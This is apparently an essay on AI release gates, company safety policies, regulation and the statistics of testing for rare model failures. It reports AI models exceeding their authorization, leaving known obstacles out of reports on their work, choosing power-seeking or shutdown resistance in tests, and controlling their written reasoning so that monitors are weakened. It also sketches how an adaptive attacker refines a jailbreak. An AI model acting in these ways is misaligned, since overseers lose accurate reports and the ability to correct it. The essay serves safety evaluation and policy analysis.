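This is twice the 0.1% limit, so the developer should wait despite the clean result. A clean result would justify release only if the tests caught a little over 95% of such cases.

Companies could reply that the inputs are guesses and that critics would attack whatever numbers they published. Collman and colleagues would welcome those attacks, because people could then argue about the actual disagreement. They point out that NASA often publishes its estimates of catastrophic failure and the levels at which it would halt. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for numbers, since NASA can draw on component tests and past flights, and nobody has comparable data on catastrophes from AI. A made-up number can also make a bad decision look rigorous. Still, a manager who releases a model is acting as if p were below B/L, even if nobody writes down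 an estimate.

The policies they criticised have since changed. Anthropic now rates the overall risk in its Risk Reports, which addresses part of the complaint, but it gives the ratings in words rather than numbers. When it moved its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, readers could not tell whether the estimated risk had risen from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 1% to 5%.

### The gates of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

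In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the Critical threshold needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees these decisions.

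The 2023 version allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it rated the risk as medium or lower with safeguards in place. The 2025 version replaced this limit with a less definite requirement that the company judge the safeguards sufficient. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI promised to announce any such loosening publicly and to check beforehand that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

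These rules may not last much longer. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes protections for each stage of a model's life, from sandboxed research to external deployment.

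The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Collman and colleagues quote, requires a safety case before "general availability" of a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds. A corporate governance body must first find the safety case for that threshold adequate. A revision in September 2025 extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. Read literally, the requirement for general availability does not cover early access, so it would not have applied to an experimental release like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

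Anthropic no longer has a general gate. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, but the policy doesn't fix a level of risk at which the officer must refuse. The company promises to keep its present protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons, or to improve on them. For highly capable models it also makes two promises to delay, both of which depend on its competitors:

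| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises for highly capable models |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor who has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay until its own reduction of risk is at least as good as theirs |
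| Anything else | No promise to delay |

The last row seems most likely to apply. In the same month that Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated research, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which met OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. The two companies define their thresholds differently, but Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that it was alone when OpenAI was this close. The second promise would require Anthropic to know a lot about the safety work of every serious rival. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

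The three gates compare as follows.

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition for release | Risks "sufficiently minimized" at the High and Critical thresholds | An adequate safety case for each threshold reached | No general condition, only the two promises to delay |
| Who decides | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | A corporate governance body | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
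| If the developer fails | No deployment until the safeguards are sufficient | No general availability | Delay, if one of the promises applies |
| Exception for competition | May loosen its requirements if a rival releases a similar model | May depend on whether others adopt similar rules | The first promise ends when Anthropic loses its lead |

At all three companies, insiders make the release decision, and the company can relax its rules in response to what rivals do. Each company argues, with some justification, that holding back achieves little if others go ahead, but the risks from separate releases add up. If ten developers each release a model with a 0.09% chance of causing a catastrophe, all ten models pass a gate set at 0.1%. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one model causes a catastrophe is about 0.9%.

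### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic had the strictest-sounding release gate in the industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk "below acceptable levels". If a model crossed a capability threshold and the company could not put the required safeguards in place, it would have to pause. In the 2023 version, Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Collman and colleagues noticed that it later removed that promise.

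The commitment also had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. At first Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version of the policy, it could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Because this was in a footnote, many people thought the commitment was firmer than it was, and Anthropic did not correct them.

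Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave three reasons for the change: it was often unclear whether a model had passed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for later models. It used biology as an example of the first problem. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies end.

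This kind of uncertainty doesn't by itself make a gate ineffective. If the developer bears the burden of proof, an unclear result means the stricter safeguards apply, and Anthropic says it applied them in such cases. But the uncertainty weakened its case for getting other companies and governments to act too. The reason about later requirements bears most directly on the pause. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest level of security against model theft was not yet possible and would probably need government help. A company that cannot meet a gate's requirements has to stop until it can. Anthropic thinks that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

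Williams and Freund disliked the change at first because they thought dropping the commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, but Anthropic will not face the same reaction if it reports that the risk is too high and then justifies the release anyway. A pause would also have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as requiring board approval for models above a certain level of capability.

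They ended up more positive. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the commitment but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why, which they prefer. They were less concerned to begin with because they had never thought a pause likely. They also credit Anthropic for keeping its existing safeguards and for saying more about models it uses only internally.

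This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it doesn't make up for the loss of the gate. If Williams and Freund are right that Anthropic would probably not have paused, the public lost less protection than many people thought when the policy changed. Even so, safety staff who argue for a delay can appeal to a promise that their company would be embarrassed to break. Under the new policy, Anthropic's staff can argue that the risk is too high, but in most situations they can't argue that the company promised to wait.

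A company can hold a model back without having promised to. In April 2026 Anthropic added to its policy that it might pause in situations its promises don't cover. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that at the end of November the company paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the training delay a proactive step and denied that a particular safety risk had caused it. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, but it can end the pause whenever it chooses.

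### The withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company said the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead in mid-November.

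This looks like a release gate that worked. A finished model fell short of OpenAI's standard, and the company never released it to customers, which shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a release. Many gates have never visibly stopped anything, so an outsider can't tell whether they are strict or let everything through.

Which gate it was is less certain. The Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm, but OpenAI's description of the problem would also fit an ordinary decision about quality. A model that exceeds its authority is a nuisance if it edits the wrong spreadsheet, but one with Critical hacking skills could break into other people's systems. OpenAI may have been concerned about either or both.

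People outside the company can confirm that GPT-6.1 never went on sale and that a successor did. To check the rest, they would need the test results, the standard OpenAI applied to them, and a record of who made the decision. OpenAI's stated practice is to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier model release, which did not require it to publish anything about a model it held back. For the first Astra model, by contrast, OpenAI published a system card with sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and warnings and whether it deceives users, along with results from outside evaluators such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

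Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card for GPT-6.2, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This is close to one of the two faults OpenAI had named in GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse in this respect, its tendency to exceed its authority may have been the deciding fault, or OpenAI may have lowered its standard. Readers could probably tell which explanation is right if they had the same test results for both models.

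OpenAI also gave up fairly little by waiting, at least by the decision rule. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so B was only the value of having a somewhat better model about seven weeks sooner. With B that low, even a small risk justifies waiting. Holding back a model would be a harder test of the gate if OpenAI expected no replacement soon and was losing customers to a competitor.

### What the law requires, and when

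Two of the most important sets of rules, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53, differ in what a company must have done by the day of release.

The EU Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. A company that signs it must set its criteria for acceptable risk in advance, with a safety margin, and may put a model on the market only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It must also send a report on the model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market. The report must include the company's reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold.

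Under the Code, a company may submit its full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the company's reasons for going ahead, so the company cannot postpone the decision that the risk is acceptable. A developer that releases a model on day 14 of its timeline would have until about day 35 to submit the full report, and day 90 would be far too late.

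This is a gate because it makes release depend on a finding about risk, but the company makes the finding itself. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale, and the public may see only a summary. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can later require a company to restrict or withdraw a model.

California's law, in force since January 2026, requires less. A developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying the model. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A developer that honestly reported a serious risk and deployed the model anyway would still have met this reporting duty.

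The law defines deployment more clearly than Anthropic's policy does. Under the law, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. So letting customers use a model for their own work before its official launch would probably count as deployment, which is the kind of case people argued about with Claude Mythos.

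The law also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to comply with it. A company that promises in its framework not to deploy a model until its safeguards are adequate could therefore be fined for breaking that promise. However, companies can change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They also have an incentive to keep their most ambitious promises out of the framework the law requires.

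Anthropic and OpenAI keep separate documents for legal purposes. Anthropic addresses its statutory duties outside its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy*. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to address California's law and the EU Code, and still uses its *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI (2026) describes the legal document as applying relevant parts of the voluntary one. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may be hard to enforce under this part of California's law.

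New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have made safety a condition of release, by banning large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill in December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and replaced most of the text with rules close to California's. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will mainly require developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on their models by the time they deploy them.

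The US has no comparable national gate. In May 2026 the press reported on plans for a federal review of models before release, but these do not seem to have led to a general legal duty. In September several leading companies signed an agreement with President Trump to police themselves. At the end of November, Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, according to Scripps News. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back".

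| Rule | What the developer owes | When | Finding of safety, or only a document? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A decision that the risks are acceptable, and a report to the AI Office | The decision before release; the full report by release, or up to 15 business days later | A finding, which the developer makes itself |
| California's SB 53 | A public transparency report, and compliance with its own framework | By the moment of deployment | A document, unless the framework demands more |
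| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same as in California | By the moment of deployment, from January 2027 | A document, unless the framework demands more |
| Federal review | No general duty | | Neither |

None of these rules gives outsiders time to object before the release. A regulator or a member of the public may receive the report on the same day the first customers receive the model. To give them a real chance to check the developer's grounds, a law would have to require the report some weeks earlier and give someone the power to stop the release.

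### What a gate adds to the evidence

When a test result is worrying, a release gate forces managers to fix the problem, get somebody to grant an exception or openly break the rule.

The pressure to pass a release gate can lead to better safety work. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers against chemical and biological misuse because it needed them to meet the standard set by its old policy. The same pressure can also lead people to look for tests that a model will pass. Which happens depends a good deal on who chooses the tests and who judges the results.

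But a gate doesn't improve the evidence it relies on. In the earlier example, a model passed tests that caught 90% of dangerous cases, which left a 0.2% probability of harm, and a gate set at 0.1% blocked its release. Suppose the managers had believed that the same tests caught 99% of such cases. They would have calculated a probability of 0.02% and released the model, in full compliance with the rule. If the true figure was 90%, the risk would have been ten times what they thought.

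## How many tests it takes to show that a failure is rare

For rare failures, a short calculation shows how much a clean test result is worth.

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of the requests it receives, where a failure might be giving someone working instructions for a poison. Testers send it n requests, each drawn independently. The chance that none of them produces a failure is (1 − p)^n. The testers don't know p, but they can work out how high it could be before a clean run became very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a 5% chance, the limit is where

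(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty sets of n tests would be free of failures. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

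Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials in which no patient had a suspected side effect, and also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. In 1995, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* pointed out the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of operations.

AI models have far more users than surgeons have patients. The table assumes 100 million uses a day.

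| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | One every ten days |

These are upper limits, and the true number of failures may be zero. Drug regulators also use the rule to classify how common side effects are, which can make an effect that nobody saw in trials look more common than it is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using the 95% limit in a later calculation to be cautious can give a misleading answer. A manager weighing a release should consider the whole range of plausible rates and whatever else is known about the model.

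For some failures, even one occurrence is too many. If people will use a model N times in a year, and the developer wants at most a 1% chance of any such failure in that year, p must be below about 0.01/N. To show this by testing alone, the developer needs 3/p clean tests, or 300 × N, which is equivalent to 300 years of use. The imaginary developer in Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires the chance of a mass-casualty event to be below one in ten million per year, so it would need tests equivalent to 30 million years of use.

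### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Safety engineers faced this problem decades ago, when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about ten billion hours. The first failure would take on average 1.1 million years to appear in tests of a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

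They then examined two shortcuts. One is to fit a curve to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after the 23rd fix. But finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years, because it would so rarely cause a failure. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large real-world systems in which about a third of the faults were also very rare, each causing an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

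The other shortcut is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the answer most versions give. If each version fails on one input in a million, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

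AI developers who put several safeguards in a row face the same difficulty. Suppose a model's refusal training fails on one harmful request in 1,000, and a classifier also misses one in 1,000. Together they let through one in a million only if they fail independently, and a request in an obscure language might get past both. The developer could measure how often both fail on the same request, but confirming a rate of one in a million would take about three million harmful test requests.

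Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines an observer's prior beliefs with test results, to examine whether other evidence could make up for the missing tests. For an observer who starts with no useful beliefs, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running another t hours without failing. This observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure to give the system an even chance of lasting another billion. An observer who can test for only 1,000 hours, and wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, must believe the system is nearly that reliable before testing begins.

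A developer's good track record is only weak evidence that its next product will rarely fail. If its method has worked on all n of its previous products, and nothing else is known, the probability that it works on the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, this is 92%. This assumes the new product is like the old ones, which is doubtful for a model that can do things its predecessors couldn't. Mathematical proof can rule out some faults, but it applies to a formal description of the software, which may not match what happens in the world. Nobody has a formal description of a harmless answer to most of what people ask a chatbot. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one of them, though Littlewood and Strigini did not expect a dramatic improvement. They wrote that even if engineers built a system that reliable, "we would not know of our achievement"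 until after a great deal of use.

Later writers on safety-critical software reached similar conclusions. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, notes that testing can show that the rate of unsafe failures is below some limit, but in practice the limit is not low enough for aircraft systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

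One solution is to rely less on the software. British guidance for nuclear plants at the time let designers assume, at best, that safety-critical software would fail once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the plant needed. An AI developer can similarly limit what a model can access, so that failures do less damage and a weaker claim about how often they happen is enough.

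Language models are also easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because thousands of copies can answer requests at the same time. If running and grading a test costs one cent, three billion tests cost $30 million, which the largest developers could afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades and accepted that faster computers had made much longer test runs feasible, but replied that the doubt then moves to whatever runs the tests and judges the outputs. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 100,000, it raises 30,000 false alarms in three billion tests. People would have to check them all to find the three or so real failures that a one in a billion rate would produce. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, on what engineers can show. The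 limit depends on the system and the evidence that people can collect about it.

Some systems are therefore much easier to assess than others. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second per test would need 16 days of testing, while flight control would need over a million years. AI testers can likewise get by with fewer tests if they use only requests that could trigger the failure. Suppose one request in 10,000 is about pathogens, and a certain dangerous failure can happen only on those. If the testers draw 10,000 tests from such requests and see no failure, the rate across all use is below three in 100 million. That means fewer than three failures a day, compared with a limit of 30,000 if they had drawn the same number of tests from all requests. This works only if they know how common the pathogen requests are and are right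 that the failure cannot happen on any others.

### Forecasting from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail throws away information. A model may refuse a request every time, or it may refuse 999 times in 1,000 and comply once, and a single try will usually not tell the two apart. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use this difference to predict failures at a much larger scale than they test. They call the chance that a given request draws out the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Their method has five steps:

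1. Draw a sample of requests, say 1,000, from the same source as the requests the model will get in use.
2. Measure each request's elicitation probability. For one exact answer, a tester can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word. For any harmful answer, the tester has to sample many replies and count.
3. Turn each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
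4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, plot the logarithm of the fraction of requests that score at least that high, and fit a straight line through the points.
5. Extend the line to the scale of deployment, and turn the scores back into probabilities.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. For a broad class of distributions, the plot in step 4 becomes nearly straight at the top end. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches, the line implies

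−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that the testers get from the fit. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks the logarithm of Q by the same factor.

Suppose that among 1,000 test requests the highest elicitation probability is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the tenth highest is one in a million (10⁻⁶). The tenth highest is roughly the worst we would expect among 100 requests. So going from 100 requests to 1,000 reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the trend follows a line through these two points, the exponent shrinks by a third of its current value each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

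| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 15 | Forecast |

Testers who tried each of the 1,000 requests once would almost certainly have seen no failures. According to the forecast, a million requests would probably include one that causes a failure about once in 15 tries. Testers can use the same curve to estimate the chance of at least one failure across all requests. Jones and colleagues found that this chance can be high even when no single request is likely to cause a failure.

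To check the method, they had a version of Claude without the usual safety training write 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the results on 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the actual results. They did this for two Claude models and for the versions of those models before safety training. For comparison, they fitted a simpler curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

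The extreme-value method's forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Its average error was a factor of about 50 because some misses were very large. The simpler curve was off by a factor of about 250 on average. It also gave too low a figure 72% of the time, against 34% for the extreme-value method, and underestimates are the worse mistake in safety work. For forecasts of how often a request would appear that worked more than a given share of the time, the extreme-value method was off by a factor of six or seven and the simpler curve by a factor of thousands, which suggests that a model's typical behaviour is a poor guide to its worst behaviour.

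Most of these tests looked for one exact sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but isn't quite what a developer worries about. A smaller experiment sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key ingredient. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also tried the method on misaligned behaviour, with 100,000 different sets of standing instructions of the kind a business gives a model. They used multiple-choice questions to test whether the model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice more likely than the good one. A model's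 answers to such questions may also differ from what it does when it can act freely.

These results make the method useful for warning that failures are likely, but they are weaker evidence that failures are rare. The longest forecasts covered a thousandfold increase in scale, while going from 1,000 test requests to 100 million uses a day is a 100,000-fold increase. Jones and colleagues think the line can be extended that far. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation, because a statistical model that fits at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and nobody can run the tests that would show it. The method also depends on dangerous requests being extreme versions of ordinary ones. If an AI model has a separate flaw triggered by an odd phrase that appears in one request in a million, the ten highest scores among 1,000 requests will probably show no sign of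 it. The 3/n bound allows for such a flaw because it assumes nothing about how failures are distributed across requests.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to do the second step with fewer samples. Testers alter the model's internal signals to create an unsafe version that fails often. They then sample answers from that version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the unsafe version. With 500 samples, they can estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000 for a given request, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no failures could only show that the probability was below six in 1,000. The method doesn't measure how common such requests are.

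*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model so that an extreme-value method forecasts its worst results more accurately. A developer would still have to check that the predicted risk was low enough. In September, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated how often twelve models would use extreme amounts of resources. The estimates varied widely with the model and the mix of prompts. The paper also notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how common behaviours are under realistic prompts, becomes less precise when the behaviours are rare enough.

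### When the assumptions fail

The 3/n bound holds if the tests are independent, the requests come in the same mix as in real use, the system doesn't change, and the testers recognise every failure. The forecasting method needs much the same conditions, plus its assumption about the worst requests.

Testers often break the first condition by writing many versions of a few questions. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions with 100 rewordings each, and the rewordings of each question nearly always pass or fail together, the testers have only about 100 independent results, which raises the bound from 0.03% to 3%.

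Missed failures weaken the bound too. If the grader catches a fraction d of failures, each test shows a failure with probability d × p, and the bound becomes 3/(d × n). After 10,000 clean tests, a grader that catches 60% of failures raises the bound from 3 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. If the grader always misses one kind of failure, the tests put no bound on how often that kind occurs. It is also hard to match the mix of test requests to real use before anyone has used the model, which is one reason developers treat early use as further testing. Even with the right mix, a model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

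Attackers can break all four conditions at once. Suppose a developer runs three million tests on requests from ordinary use, sees no failures, and concludes that the failure rate is below one in a million. Suppose also that a harmful request gets through only if its wording has seven particular features, each of which appears by chance in one request out of ten. The true rate is then one in ten million, so the developer's conclusion is correct. An attacker who tried wordings at random would need about ten million attempts.

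But attackers learn from the replies. If each helpful feature of a wording makes the refusal a little weaker, an attacker can keep that feature and look for the next. Each takes about ten attempts to find, so finding all seven takes about 70. The attacker then posts the wording online and 5,000 people copy it. The model now receives thousands of copies of a wording that hardly ever appeared in ordinary use, and the copies tend to succeed together. Some of the users ask for the answer in code, which the grader wasn't built to recognise. When the developer finds out and retrains the model to refuse that wording, the model that passed the three million tests is no longer in use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that only a long run without failures after the fix can show that it didn't.

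Jones and colleagues studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they leave adaptive ones for later work. Developers can search for failures themselves, by hiring experts to attack the model or by using programs that improve a request step by step. Such a search can find a failure that random tests would miss, but that failure may be too rare ever to come up in use, or developers may look in the wrong place and find nothing. If experts attack a model for two weeks without success, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, however many requests they sent, because they didn't draw the requests at random from real use. Their failure is evidence about how much effort a similar attacker would need, but someone with more time or a better idea may still succeed.

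## Why test results may not hold for the released system

The 3/n bound describes the model the testers had, in the settings they used. Customers may get a later version, with other tools, and use it in ways the testers didn't try. A developer that applies the result to the released system assumes that these differences don't matter. Which differences matter depends on the kind of test.

### Three kinds of test

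A *capability test* measures whether a model can do a harmful task, such as breaking into a well-defended network. If it can't, the risk of that harm is small even if every safeguard fails. A *safeguard test* measures whether people can get harmful help from a model able to give it. A *behaviour test* measures whether a model tends to do harm that nobody asked for, such as by deceiving its user or exceeding its authority. Behaviour tests are the least developed of the three, and *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls them "still nascent".

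| Kind of test | Reassuring result | Conclusion | What could overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model fails at the harmful task | It can't do it | Better prompts or tools, or further training |
| Safeguard | Attackers don't get the help they want | It can, but the safeguards prevent it | A new kind of attack, or theft of the model |
| Behaviour | The model passes up chances to misbehave | It can, but doesn't tend to | Real use that differs from the test, or a model that recognises the test |

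As models improve, developers become less able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. Once OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra had critical hacking skills, its case for releasing the model had to depend on safeguards and the model's behaviour.

A model that refuses a question about biology gets the same score as a model that doesn't know the answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of whether Astra's predecessor could get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version OpenAI planned to launch refused the task. A "railfree" version, which had not learned to refuse, set a record on it, although SecureBio thought the model's method would be inconvenient in practice. A tester who had only the launch version could have scored it zero and concluded that the model lacked the ability.

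### Why not finding an ability is weak evidence

One genuine success shows that a model can do the test task, but a failure may only mean that the testers didn't bring out the ability, as Collman and colleagues noted. Drawing out a model's best possible performance is called *elicitation*, and it can include fine-tuning, which is extra training for the task.

In the earlier release-gate example, tests that caught 90% of dangerous cases left a 0.2% risk after a clean result. If poorer elicitation had meant the tests caught only 60%, the risk would have been about 0.8%. It is hard to know how good the elicitation was when the tests found nothing.

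*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) says it is extremely likely that current tests miss important threats or reveal too little of what models can do. Testers can compensate by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as access to a version of the model without safety training. But a conclusion that the model is safe then holds only while nobody steals it, since a thief would have the same advantages.

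OpenAI had committed to testing specially fine-tuned models for misuse. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found in April 2025 that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned that the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it follows best practice and documents what it does.

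High scores also need interpreting, because a model may pass a biology exam and still be of little use to someone in a laboratory. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that existing tests don't provide strong evidence that AI can help amateurs make biological weapons, largely because the tests reveal so little. It still considers Anthropic largely justified in tightening its safeguards. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies often publish strong scores and call the model safe without explaining why the scores support that conclusion.

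### Other versions, tools and settings

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI's testers often tested checkpoints that the company later changed. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Outside testers usually have to rely on the developer to tell them whether the version they test matches the one released. METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio had several checkpoints and reported on the one it understood to be representative of the launch version. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a "near-final, representative version" of Astra.

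Late training can still change properties that matter for safety. OpenAI found that as Astra's final stage of training went on, the model became better at controlling its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Monitors read this reasoning to catch misbehaviour, so a test on an early checkpoint would have made the monitoring look more trustworthy than it was for the finished model.

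Models and their instructions keep changing after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in real conversations. For the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. This may be partly because OpenAI updated the models' standing instructions during that time.

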